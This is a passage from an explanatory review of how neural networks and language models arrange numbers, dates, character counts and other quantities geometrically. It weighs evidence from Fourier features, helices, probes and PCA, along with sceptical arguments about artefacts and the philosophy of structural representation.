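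*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same arrangement in a network with 512 neurons trained on addition modulo 23. Each neuron had one frequency, all 11 frequencies appeared, and the neurons had nearly equal magnitudes. If the neurons were also split about evenly among the frequencies, the network would place all 23 numbers almost equally far apart.

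Deeper networks, and those that learn a vector for each number before the hidden layer, use far fewer frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of giving the right answer a higher score than every wrong one, by a margin of a tenth of the maximum score. Twelve frequencies give the same guarantee for a modulus ten thousand times as large.

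The calculation doesn't determine which frequencies appear. He and colleagues show that the frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the random initial weights determine which one dominates. Two networks can therefore learn the same method, but one may place 0 closer to 1 and the other may place it closer to 5. So the view predicts the kind of arrangement but not the particular distances.

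Changing the operation while keeping the same numbers tests this view directly. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number. Earlier researchers had found no simple pattern of frequencies in such networks because they looked for waves in counting order. The pattern is simple when the numbers are arranged by their discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, that order is 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, the successive powers of 3. Multiplying two of these numbers adds their exponents, so a network that places them around a circle in this order can multiply by rotation. The same numbers therefore have a different geometry in networks that multiply than in networks that add.

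The objective view can also explain that result, since the correct outputs changed too. A better test keeps the task and changes only how the network combines its inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues ran such a test with networks that receive the vectors for a and b side by side instead of added together. The first layer then formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, in four dimensions. Adding the two circles' coordinates flattens the torus into the disc found in the other networks. The data and the correct answers were the same, so the objective alone can't account for the difference.

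### The number helix

Ordinary language models also place numbers on circles. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J 6B, along with Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the vectors for the numbers 0 to 99 with a straight line and four Fourier features, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each feature is a pair of directions that encodes a number's sine and cosine at one period. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so they call the arrangement a generalised helix.

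Period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and period 10 tracks the last digit. If the line and circles are perpendicular, which is roughly true in GPT-J, the squared distance between two numbers is

s² × gap² + Σ 4r² sin²(π × gap/T),

where s is the spacing along the line and the sum runs over the periods T, each with its own radius r. When the gap is 10, the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 contribute nothing. A number can therefore be closer to one with the same last digit than to one in between, which breaks the ranking of distances.

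To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it an addition problem with the first number changed. They replaced the vector for the changed number with the fitted vector for the original number and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. At the best layer, the helix raised the score by 7.21, and the complete original vector raised it by 8.34. Nine principal components, the same number of dimensions as the helix, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial curve by 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in random order had no such effect. Removing the helix directions hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

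There is good evidence that addition in GPT-J depends on the helix, but the evidence for how is less complete. Attention copies the helices for a and b to the last token, and several later layers then build a helix for a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that these layers use the same trigonometry as the small networks, but they couldn't isolate that step. The helix also doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers. Nine principal components worked better than the helix for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation.

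A model could add numbers represented along a straight line if it could read their positions exactly. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that models use circles because circles are more accurate, just as people add with decimal digits instead of a slide rule. Their preliminary tests suggest that GPT-J's linear representation is too noisy for reliable addition.

### When Fourier features become usable

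Finding a period in a model's number vectors is weak evidence that the model can use it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for periods with the Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a pattern repeats at each period. They found strong signals, or spikes, at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model and set of word vectors they examined. The spikes appeared even in a count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

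The stricter test is whether a linear probe can read a number's last digit. Fu and colleagues trained models of roughly 300 million parameters or fewer on the same 10 billion tokens and scored them on this test from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). A transformer scored 85, but an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, was at chance even though it had a stronger spike at period 10. Adding residual connections, which let information skip a layer, raised the LSTM's score to 39.

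A spike at period 10 shows only that the *average* vectors for different last digits differ. Fu and colleagues illustrate this by placing each number n on a line at

A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit).

With A = 5 and B = 0.03, the numbers from 0 to 999 form ten separate clusters, one for each last digit. With B = 31, the digits alternate along the line and no linear probe can exceed 10.9 percent accuracy. The spike is equally high in both cases because B doesn't affect the differences between the averages.

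Much of the usable structure comes from text. When Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers in each document with sequences of numbers from elsewhere, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29, although the spikes hardly changed. When they instead drew each number independently at its usual frequency, the score fell to chance. The words around a number therefore help arrange the vectors, as expected under the view that geometry copies text.

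Models trained only on addition have no such text to copy, and the geometry they learned depended on the tokenizer, which splits the input into tokens. With one token for every three digits, a model adding nine-digit numbers has to work out each part of the answer separately. For example, 600 + 700 produces the token 300 and carries 1, so the model is adding modulo 1,000. These models learned nearly perfect representations of remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. When every number and sum fitted into a single token, the model never had to take a remainder. The geometry then varied with the random seed and the training method, and the probes performed near chance. Whether these models could add pairs of numbers left out of training also depended on the seed and the method, whereas the models with several tokens per number learned to add reliably. On this view, the geometry depends on the calculation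 behind each output token, so models trained on the same task can learn different geometries.

The number base matters for the same reason. Training on base-15 addition gave usable remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead. Base 16 gave none, which Fu and colleagues attribute to 16 not splitting into factors with no common divisor. Large models trained on ordinary text can also learn periods that don't come from decimal notation. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 84 for remainders modulo 7, while most smaller models were at or near chance.

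### Counting characters to the end of a line

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, and a language model that predicts such text has to detect when the next word won't fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, does this. The model receives only tokens, which don't indicate how many characters they contain, so it has to count the characters in each line.

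The researchers averaged the model's vectors for each count from 1 to 150 characters since the last line break. The averages lay along a twisting curve, although a linear probe could read the count with an R² of 0.985. Six dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the averages.

A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts apart, and the model rescales its vectors, which limits how much length helps. Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that ripples through a few dimensions is a compromise, and the ripples make close counts easier to distinguish. For example, if the counts are evenly spaced round a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.042 apart. If the same vector length is divided equally among three circles, which the counts go round once, twice and three times, neighbours are 0.090 apart.

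Doing this distorts longer distances. In the three-circle example, the distance between counts 25 apart is 1.63, but between counts 50 apart it is only 1.41. Gurnee and colleagues observed a similar pattern in the model, where similarity falls as counts get farther apart and then partly recovers. They explain it as the best approximation, in a few dimensions, to an arrangement in which each count resembles only its neighbours. The distance along the curve can still grow steadily with the count, but straight-line distances no longer follow the order of the differences between counts.

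To find the space left on a line, the model compares the current count with the width of earlier lines, which it represents on a similar curve at the line-break tokens. An attention head compares tokens by applying linear transformations to their vectors and taking an inner product. Some heads in Claude twist one curve along the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The inner product is then largest when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. Rotation makes this possible, as it does in modular addition, because turning each circle by a fixed angle moves every count forward by the same amount. If both quantities lay on straight lines, the product would grow with each of them and would not peak where they nearly matched.

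A single head can't measure the remaining space precisely. For example, one head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. The model uses about three heads with different offsets, and their combined output separates all the values in the relevant range. Later, it represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary fitted to the averages distinguished places where the line breaks from places where it doesn't with an AUC of 0.91.

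Interventions confirm that the model uses the curve. Removing its six dimensions seriously impaired only the prediction of line breaks. Replacing the count at the end of a 42-character line with another count changed whether the model broke the line. In the output of programs that compare files, "@@" can mark a place to start counting. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into ordinary prose, some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the next break reliably.

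Ripples alone don't favour the view that computation sets the geometry, since Karkada and colleagues derived similar waves for months from word counts. But documents rarely include a count of the characters so far in a line, so the model can't learn this curve from words for neighbouring counts and has to build it from token lengths. In the first layer, several attention heads each produce outputs along a nearly straight line, and the curve appears only when the model adds these outputs together.

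## The view that apparent geometry proves little

Ripples like those in Claude's representations of character counts also appear in data that involves no counting. Sceptics about representational geometry can accept that a network's vectors have some order, but they use facts like this to argue that the usual methods of analysis would find an attractive curve or a high score in a great many sets of vectors, so finding one is weak evidence about the network.

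### Arches from a straight sequence

Suppose five items, A to E, lie on a path that starts with A at the origin. Each later item is one step of length 1 from the item before it, at right angles to all the earlier steps. The vectors are (0,0,0,0), (1,0,0,0), (1,1,0,0), (1,1,1,0) and (1,1,1,1). By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared straight-line distance between any two items equals the number of steps between them.

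Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, give the recipe for turning a table of squared distances into a picture. From each entry, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, add the average of the whole table, and multiply the result by −½. For A and B this gives −½(1 − 2 − 1.4 + 1.6) = 0.4, which is the inner product of their vectors measured from the common centre. The eigenvectors of the new table then give the coordinates, as those of the co-occurrence table did for months. PCA on the vectors gives the same ones:

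| Item | Squared distance to A, B, C, D, E | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| B | 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| C | 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 | 0 | −0.54 |
| D | 3, 2, 1, 0, 1 | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| E | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | −0.97 | 0.44 |

The first component is half a cosine wave and the second is a whole one. Plotted against each other, they form an arch, and together they account for 84 percent of the variation. The arch appears because distance grows more slowly than the number of steps between items. E is four steps from A and B is one, but E is only twice as far away. If distance were proportional to the number of steps, the second component would be zero and the items would lie on a line.

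Random steps in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a random walk produces almost the same table. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved that the kth principal component of a long walk accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61 percent for the first and 15 percent for the second. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely followed the predicted waves. They were questioning a popular kind of plot, in which a network's weights move along a smooth curve during training, because a random walk gives similar curves.

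The effect also occurs in real data. Diaconis and colleagues compared 401 members of the United States House of Representatives by how often they disagreed in 669 votes in 2005, using a formula that compressed the longer distances. The resulting plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party. A model that places members at equal intervals along a left–right line reproduces the bend, so the bend is not evidence of a second political dimension. In *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, Su-Chan Park (2024) links principal components to waves in physical systems that look the same from every position. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on Maxwell Shinn's study of such phantom oscillations, Dyer and Kording (2023) caution more generally that the directions of highest variance need not match the simplest account of what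 produced the data.

The reply is that the artefact requires a real order in the data. PCA never receives the labels, so if the years come out in sequence along an arch, the network must have placed neighbouring years close together. The sceptics' argument removes the reason to think the bend or the ripples mean anything, but the sequence is still evidence of order. The argument is also weaker against closed loops than against arches. In the example, A and E are the farthest apart in the plot, whereas a loop of weekdays requires Sunday's vector to be close to Monday's.

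The sizes of the waves are more informative than their presence. A long random walk gives the first component four times the variance of the second. Karkada and colleagues' account of word counts predicts different ratios, which depend on how quickly co-occurrence falls, so measuring the ratios could contradict it.

### Probes that could fit anything

A linear probe has one adjustable weight for each number in the activation vector. If there are no more items than weights, and no item's vector is a weighted sum of the others, the probe can fit any values exactly. With 3,072 weights, it could put the 48 contiguous American states in their correct positions or in random ones. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make the same point about raw co-occurrence counts. These counts have so many dimensions that, for any map of moderate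 size, there is almost certainly a linear function of them that produces it.

Held-out items remove this problem, because a probe fitted to random positions can't predict the position of a state it has not seen. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes passed that test. But success on held-out items doesn't establish that the network produced the map, since the map may already be in the input. Li and colleagues give an example from dynamical systems. Suppose a network receives successive readings of one quantity from a system with three hidden variables. By a theorem of Floris Takens, seven consecutive readings are generally enough to reconstruct a smoothly distorted copy of the whole system, so finding such a copy inside the network wouldn't be evidence of learning.

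Some researchers propose calling a model of the world "learned" only if an equally simple probe can't find it in the input. This comparison is less fair when the input and the activations differ greatly in size, because the probe has more weights when it reads the larger one. A fairer control is then a random function with the same input and output sizes, such as an untrained copy of the network. Researchers have used an untrained copy as a baseline for a map of Manhattan. If the probe does as well on the untrained copy as on the trained network, training has added nothing that the probe can detect.

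Li and colleagues doubt that Gurnee and Tegmark's maps have met this standard, because co-occurrence counts already contain a rough map. The objection seems too strong for a language model. Llama's input is a short string of tokens, not a table of counts, and the tokens of "Lyon" don't contain its latitude. Spelling gives some information about location, since a place whose name ends in "-ville" is more likely to be in France or America than in Japan, but Llama must have learned the rest from its training text.

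### High scores from the wrong feature

RSA can give a high score to a network that stores only something related to the domain metric. Suppose a network records only whether each of six consecutive years falls in the first three or the last three. Years in the same half share a vector, and all pairs from different halves are equally far apart. The rank correlation between these distances and the actual gaps between years is 0.68, although the network does not encode the order of years within either half.

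Shuffling the labels, as Cowley and colleagues did for temperature words, guards against chance but not against this confound, because which half a year falls in is related to its date. A better check is to calculate the correlation within each half, as Barenholtz did for latitude within countries. The choice of items adds uncertainty too. Shi and colleagues shuffled each of their comparisons 500 times, but their comparisons on Wikipedia images used a single sample of 1,024 inputs, so their margins of error don't include the variation between samples.

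A second problem is that features can be equally important to a network and still account for very different shares of the variance in its activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments that Lampinen and others published in 2024, in which a small network learned to report two independent yes-or-no features of its input. One was easy, because a weighted sum of the inputs gave the answer, and the other was highly nonlinear. The network reported both perfectly on new inputs. In the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than 50 percent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 percent. If both features are evenly split between yes and no, the average vectors for the easy feature's two values are about 3.2 times as far apart as those for the hard one.

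A plot of the top components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and almost none for the hard one. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) was also misleading, because it scored a network trained on both features as very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard tasks were less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy tasks.

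The gap arises partly because networks usually learn simple features first, and training the hard feature first narrowed it. How often a feature occurs in the data also matters. The rest of the gap comes from the many ways to compute a nonlinear feature. Two networks can divide up the inputs differently and still reach the same answer, and no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and image networks.

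These experiments weaken the inference from similar distances to similar computation, and so weaken some of the evidence that networks converge. They also mean that not finding a circle in the first few components is weak evidence that there is none. But a bias towards simple features would not create a ring of months in calendar order, so it is a poor explanation of the rings researchers have found.

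Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of the separation between distance and computation. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The calculation is correct even though the stored patterns look unrelated to the numbers. This proves that a system can compute with a quantity without any visible geometry, though no one suggests that training produces this kind of encryption.

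### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for Bertrand Russell's theory that people know only the structure of the physical world. We can pair any seven coins with the seven weekdays and call two coins "three apart" if their weekdays are three days apart, and so on for every other gap. The coins then have a relation that matches the week exactly, including its distances. So if we know only that *some* relation among the coins has the structure of the week, we know only that there are seven coins.

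Researchers who study networks have less freedom than this. The input determines which vector belongs to Wednesday, and they usually fix the relation in advance, such as straight-line distance. Seven points on a ring can come in 360 different orders, not counting rotations and reflections, so the calendar order would appear by chance one time in 360. But a researcher who tries hundreds of layers, projections and metrics regains much of that freedom.

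Philosophers' second reply is that a structural match makes something a representation only if the system exploits the match. Nicholas Shea has developed this view most fully. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides the requirement into two conditions. First, later processing must be sensitive to the relation between the system's internal states. Slight differences in colour between neurons might match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences. Second, the match must help explain why the system succeeds at its task. Distances between states of a frog's brain might mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not explain how the frog catches flies.

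The second condition is harder to apply to language models, because the statistics of text partly share the structure of colours, cities and dates. A model might exploit only its match with text, and its match with the world would then be a side effect. Williams argues that which match the model exploits depends partly on how it was trained. If Poland had just moved its capital to Kraków and few people had written about the move, "Warsaw" would still be a successful answer for a model trained only to predict text, but a failure for one also trained to be truthful.

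Williams proposes adjusting the activations so that their geometry comes closer either to the world or to the statistics of text, and measuring which change improves the model's performance more. The test needs cases where the two differ. For example, Australia probably appears more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. Chen and colleagues carried out part of this test in 2023. When they pushed the activations for a city away from its true coordinates, two language models became worse at naming its country. Pushing towards the true coordinates helped only a little. Williams notes that they didn't try adjusting the activations towards text statistics, and that they judged the models by whether their answers were true, although the models were trained to predict text.

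Other philosophers put less weight on structure. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that an internal state refers to something in the world if the state carries information about that thing, perhaps indirectly, and has a suitable history of selection. On that account, a model could represent dates without preserving any distances between them.

Shea's condition must also be applied separately to each of the five grades of claim. A model that uses only the order of years exploits only a match in order. Even if the distances between its representations of years happened to be proportional to the distances between the years themselves, that proportion would not count as part of what the model represents, because the model does not use it.

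### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that a network can perform well even when its internal representations are disorganised. They studied networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's position and distance from the centre and returning its colour. Visitors to the website Picbreeder evolved such networks by viewing 15 pictures at a time and choosing the parents of the next generation. One line of descent produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote that network in ordinary layers without changing its calculation. They then trained a network with the same architecture from random weights, using gradient descent, the usual training method, until it drew the same skull.

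Because the networks take only a pixel's position as input, any neuron's activity across all pixels can be viewed as a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures became symmetrical in early layers, and separate neurons represented features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, they were irregular patchworks with no left–right symmetry until the output. A neuron with a symmetrical picture responds equally to a pixel and its mirror image, so mirror-image pixels tend to have similar activation vectors in the evolved network. In the trained network, those vectors remain dissimilar until the output, although both networks give mirror-image pixels the same colours.

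Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity with several separate mechanisms, and entangled, because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or close one eye, while in the trained network it produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues still found this disorder when they looked along principal components instead of single neurons, when they used a standard type of neuron, and when they examined two other pictures. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis as the causal claim that two representations can agree on all the observed data and still behave differently under an intervention.

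The experiment shows that a network can produce perfect output without an orderly interior, but it is much weaker evidence of how common disorder is in large models. The network was trained on every pixel of a single picture, so it never had to generalise as a language model does with new text, and nothing in its task rewarded using one representation for both halves of the skull. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a shared representation of symmetry, though they think it might also produce more fracture. Gradient descent may not be the cause either, since in earlier work the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder also produced bloated networks when researchers made matching a target picture its explicit goal.

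The evidence that large models have fractured representations is thin. GPT-3, a model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three out of three trials but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o replaced chosen numbers in a list correctly three times out of three but failed all three times with words in a sentence, which could come from a tendency to produce grammatical sentences. Kumar and colleagues reply that models may behave better only because they were trained on wider data, while the same fractures remain. If so, behaviour can't settle the question, and researchers must examine the models' internals. Nanda and colleagues did this for a network trained by gradient descent on modular addition and found that it used one method for all pairs of numbers, so fracture is not inevitable.

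### Making rival shapes compete

Many of the sceptics' complaints concern researchers who look for one shape and stop when they find it. One remedy is Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling, which Tiblias and colleagues use to compare candidate shapes. They tried seven shapes on short texts in which three people each did something at a stated time, and the model had to name the right person. The main tests used three open models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and larger Llama models gave broadly similar results.

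| Times in the text | Question | Best shape |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the year | Who acted first? | Circle |
| Dates of the year | Who was born in spring? | Separate clusters |
| Durations, from a day to four years | Whose workshop ends first? | Logarithmic line |
| Frequencies, from daily to every six years | Who does it more often? | Logarithmic line |
| Events of the twentieth century | Who is oldest? | Half-circle |

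The first two rows use the same kind of text, but the shape at the end of the prompt changes with the question. This favours the view that computation determines the geometry. The circle is harder to explain on that view. To decide which of two dates comes first in the year, a model needs a line from January to December, but a circle puts 31 December next to 1 January. Here the model seems to keep a shape it learned elsewhere.

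When Tiblias and colleagues fitted a flat surface to durations and starting dates together, Llama 3.2 3B scored 2.17 with the true labels and, as expected, much lower with shuffled ones, at 0.47 (higher is better). For cities, a sphere fit better than the alternatives in all three models. In Llama it scored 2.29, compared with 2.12 for distances measured over the Earth's surface. The sphere's distances are straight lines through the globe, like the chords of the weekday circle.

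The method can only rank the shapes a researcher supplies, and Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 rounds of resampling to separate the top-ranked shape from the second. They suggest that a model may hold several geometries at once. They also warn that the logarithmic lines could be an artefact, because the durations and frequencies in their texts were spaced logarithmically. The older objection about arches also applies to the half-circle for years, since distances that level off would favour a half-circle over a line whatever their source.

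To test whether the model uses these structures, Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to the directions they found. Noise in as few as two dimensions reduced Llama's accuracy, while noise in random sets of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the information in those directions, but not that it uses the shape, because noise would do similar damage whether the dates lay on a circle, on a line or in no order at all.

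### Questions that divide the five views

The five views disagree about what would change a network's distances. One question is whether better networks would lose the distortions in their training text or keep them. Others are whether a new objective would rearrange the same data, and whether a different way of combining the inputs would change the shape even if the data and the correct answers stayed the same. The sceptics first ask whether the shape would still be there after a fair comparison with other shapes, an untrained network and any simpler feature that varies with the domain.

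## Which distance is kept for numbers and colours

Many domains have more than one reasonable metric. The distance between two numbers can be their plain difference, which suits counting and makes 99 and 100 neighbours. It can also be the difference between their logarithms, which suits comparing prices by ratio and makes going from 1 to 2 as big a step as going from 100 to 200. For a mistyped door code, where only the number of wrong digits matters, a suitable metric is the edit distance, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string of digits into the other.

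| Pair | Plain difference | Difference in natural logarithm | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 99 and 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 100 and 200 | 100 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 785 and 685 | 100 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 785 and 791 | 6 | 0.01 | 2 |

Even the closest pairs differ between the three metrics, so a test of a network's number distances has to specify which metric it uses.

### Even or compressed spacing

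In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave Llama-2 and Mistral models addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits, and fitted linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number. They used logarithms because regression on raw values over such a wide range was unreliable. The probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, and small nonlinear probes did no better. The recovery was rough, with fewer than half the predictions within 1 percent of the true number at any layer. Later papers often cite the study as evidence that models space numbers evenly, but recovering the logarithm with a weighted sum does not show that 10, 20 and 30 lie at equal intervals.

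*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) uses logarithmic targets too. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) compares logarithmic and plain targets directly, using pairs of lengths in metric units. Probes on a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, recovered the difference between the logarithms of the two lengths much more accurately than the plain difference. This favours compression, though the plain difference is harder to fit however the model represents length, because a few enormous lengths can dominate the errors.

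In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) used PCA to avoid choosing a target. They prompted six models to repeat numbers from groups around successive powers of ten, and projected the resulting activation vectors onto their first principal component. They then calculated a scaling index, the factor by which the gap between one group and the next grows at each step. Even spacing gives an index of 10 and logarithmic spacing gives 1. An index below 1 means the spacing is more compressed than logarithmic.

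| Model | Rank correlation with the numbers (PCA) | Scaling index (PCA) | Scaling index (fitted to the numbers) | Rank correlation for letter strings (PCA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 | 0.45 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
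| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 | 0.57 |

With PCA, every model's spacing is much closer to logarithmic than to even, although Llama 3.1 8B orders the numbers so poorly that its index means little. The fourth column uses partial least squares, which finds the direction that varies most closely with a supplied target, here the numbers themselves. This method shows less compression in every model and none in Mistral, though the Mistral estimate is very uncertain. The two methods also mostly selected different layers. A researcher can therefore make the same model's number line look logarithmic or much more even by choosing a different projection, as sceptics about geometry would expect.

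The last column is a control with random strings of letters, matched in length to the numbers. Length matters because the number of digits in a whole number is a rounded logarithm of that number, so a network that recorded only a number's length would get a scaling index near 1. In Pythia and Mistral, the first component ordered the letter strings well, so these models represent length. It accounted for 16 to 24 percent of the variance for letters, compared with 31 to 60 percent for numbers, which suggests length is not the whole explanation.

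### Numbers as strings of digits

The digits 911 can be a quantity or a telephone number, and a language model has to predict text that uses them in both ways. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They then tested how well different metrics predicted the ratings. Their numerical metric was

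1 − exp(−|log x − log y|),

which is the same as 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. On this metric 1 and 2 are 0.5 apart, as are 100 and 200, and no two numbers are more than 1 apart.

This ratio metric alone accounted for about 61 percent of the variance in the ratings, averaged over the models, and edit distance alone for 21 percent. Together they accounted for 73 percent, less than the sum because numbers of similar size often share digits. Replacing the ratio metric with the plain difference lowered the combined figure to 57 percent.

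The mixture changed with context. Writing the numbers as int(785), which programmers use to mark a whole number, lowered the share for edit distance to 16 percent, while writing them as str(785), which marks a string, raised it to 31 percent. Unfamiliar notation had a larger effect. For Llama 3.1 70B, edit distance accounted for 11 percent of the variance when numbers were written in decimal and 37 percent when the same quantities were written in base 4.

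Because ratings are only a model's outputs, Marjieh and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of the prompt. The output of a probe trained to recover the ratio metric had a correlation of 0.92 with that metric and 0.39 with edit distance. The model therefore had information about both distances after reading a pair of numbers, but the probe did not measure the distance between the two numbers' own vectors.

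The confusion can affect decisions. Marjieh and colleagues told the models that they needed a compound at 785 parts per million and could choose between test tubes containing 685 and 791. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly chose the number with more matching digits in 37 percent of questions like this, and in 47 percent when the numbers had five digits. GPT-4o was wrong less than 1 percent of the time with either length, so a model can be influenced by digits when it rates similarity and still choose correctly.

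Models that turn a whole text into one vector seem to rely on digits even more. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that the similarity between their vectors for two numbers follows how much the numbers overlap as strings more closely than it follows their numerical distance. Newer and larger models showed the same pattern.

### Weber's law in language models

In 1834 the physiologist Ernst Weber proposed that the smallest difference a person can notice is a fixed proportion of the stimulus. Someone who can just tell 10 grams from 11 can just tell 100 grams from 110. A logarithmic scale with the same blur everywhere produces this law, because equal ratios are equal distances on it.

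In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether language models follow Weber's law in their activations and in their answers. The main tests used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Cacioli put 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into five short sentences, averaged the vectors for each number, and compared the distances between all 325 pairs of vectors with different measures of distance between the numbers. In Llama's best layers, logarithmic distance accounted for 83 to 88 percent of the variance in vector distances, and plain difference for 14 to 32 percent. Logarithmic distance fitted better than plain difference in all 16 later layers of both models. It also fitted better in a Qwen model that Cacioli added afterwards, though the fit was looser.

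Cacioli then separated the effect of size from that of length. Log magnitude accounted for 55 to 63 percent of the variance in distances and digit count for 8 to 15 percent, each after controlling for the other. This largely answers the objection that the compression comes from digit count. It is a weaker answer to Marjieh and colleagues, because digit count does not measure shared digits, such as the two that 785 and 685 have in common. The test also used only multiples of ten from 20 upwards, so it could not detect the circles for the last digit that other researchers have found in number vectors.

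Cacioli explains the conflicting results by noting that a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short ranges. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 1 to 2 is about 700 times as long as the step from 999 to 1,000, but the steps between 100 and 110 differ by less than 10 percent. A linear probe can therefore recover values well even when the overall spacing is compressed. This explanation is sensible, but the results conflict less than Cacioli suggests. Cacioli says Zhu and colleagues found that linear targets suited the probes better than logarithmic ones, although all their probes had logarithmic targets.

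The result is also weaker than strict proportionality. Cacioli fitted the formula

distance = a + b × |log n₁ − log n₂|,

where the constant a allows even the closest pairs to be some distance apart. A good fit means that distance rises steadily with the logarithmic gap, but doubling the gap need not double the distance.

Models with compressed geometry did not always make compressed judgements. Cacioli asked the models which of two quantities was larger, using phrases such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama could tell quantities apart when they differed by about 20 percent, and Qwen could when they differed by about 18 percent. Both figures fall in the human range of 10 to 25 percent, but with wide margins of error. Mistral needed a difference of 53 percent, and its judgements followed the difference between the quantities more closely than their ratio. It was also at chance when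 comparing ordinary numerals, despite having the same kind of geometry as Llama.

Both main models did no better than chance at comparing durations or lengths, although their vectors for these also fitted a logarithmic scale. The units may explain both results. The models placed "120 seconds" closer to other numbers of seconds than to "2 minutes", so they seem to group quantities partly by unit. Because seconds, minutes and hours are in order of size, this grouping would produce much of the apparent scale even if the models did not represent duration itself.

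### Human number sense and its noise

A human-like number sense requires more than compression, because people's estimates also become less precise as numbers grow, with a spread roughly proportional to the number. Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, looked for this pattern in models by measuring how much the vector for each number varied across the five sentences. The variation shrank slightly as numbers grew. Along the main direction of magnitude, the fitted trend implies that the vector for 1,000 varied only about a quarter as much as the vector for 1 in the two instruction-tuned models.

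Cacioli tested whether variation grows in proportion to the number. That standard is too strict for a scale that is already logarithmic, where constant variation is enough to produce Weber's law. The models also miss this easier standard, but by much less, and in the full activation space variation declined by only 10 to 15 percent. Variation had a rank correlation of about 0.84 with how often a number appears in text. Cacioli suggests that the vectors for common numbers vary more because those numbers occur in more kinds of sentence.

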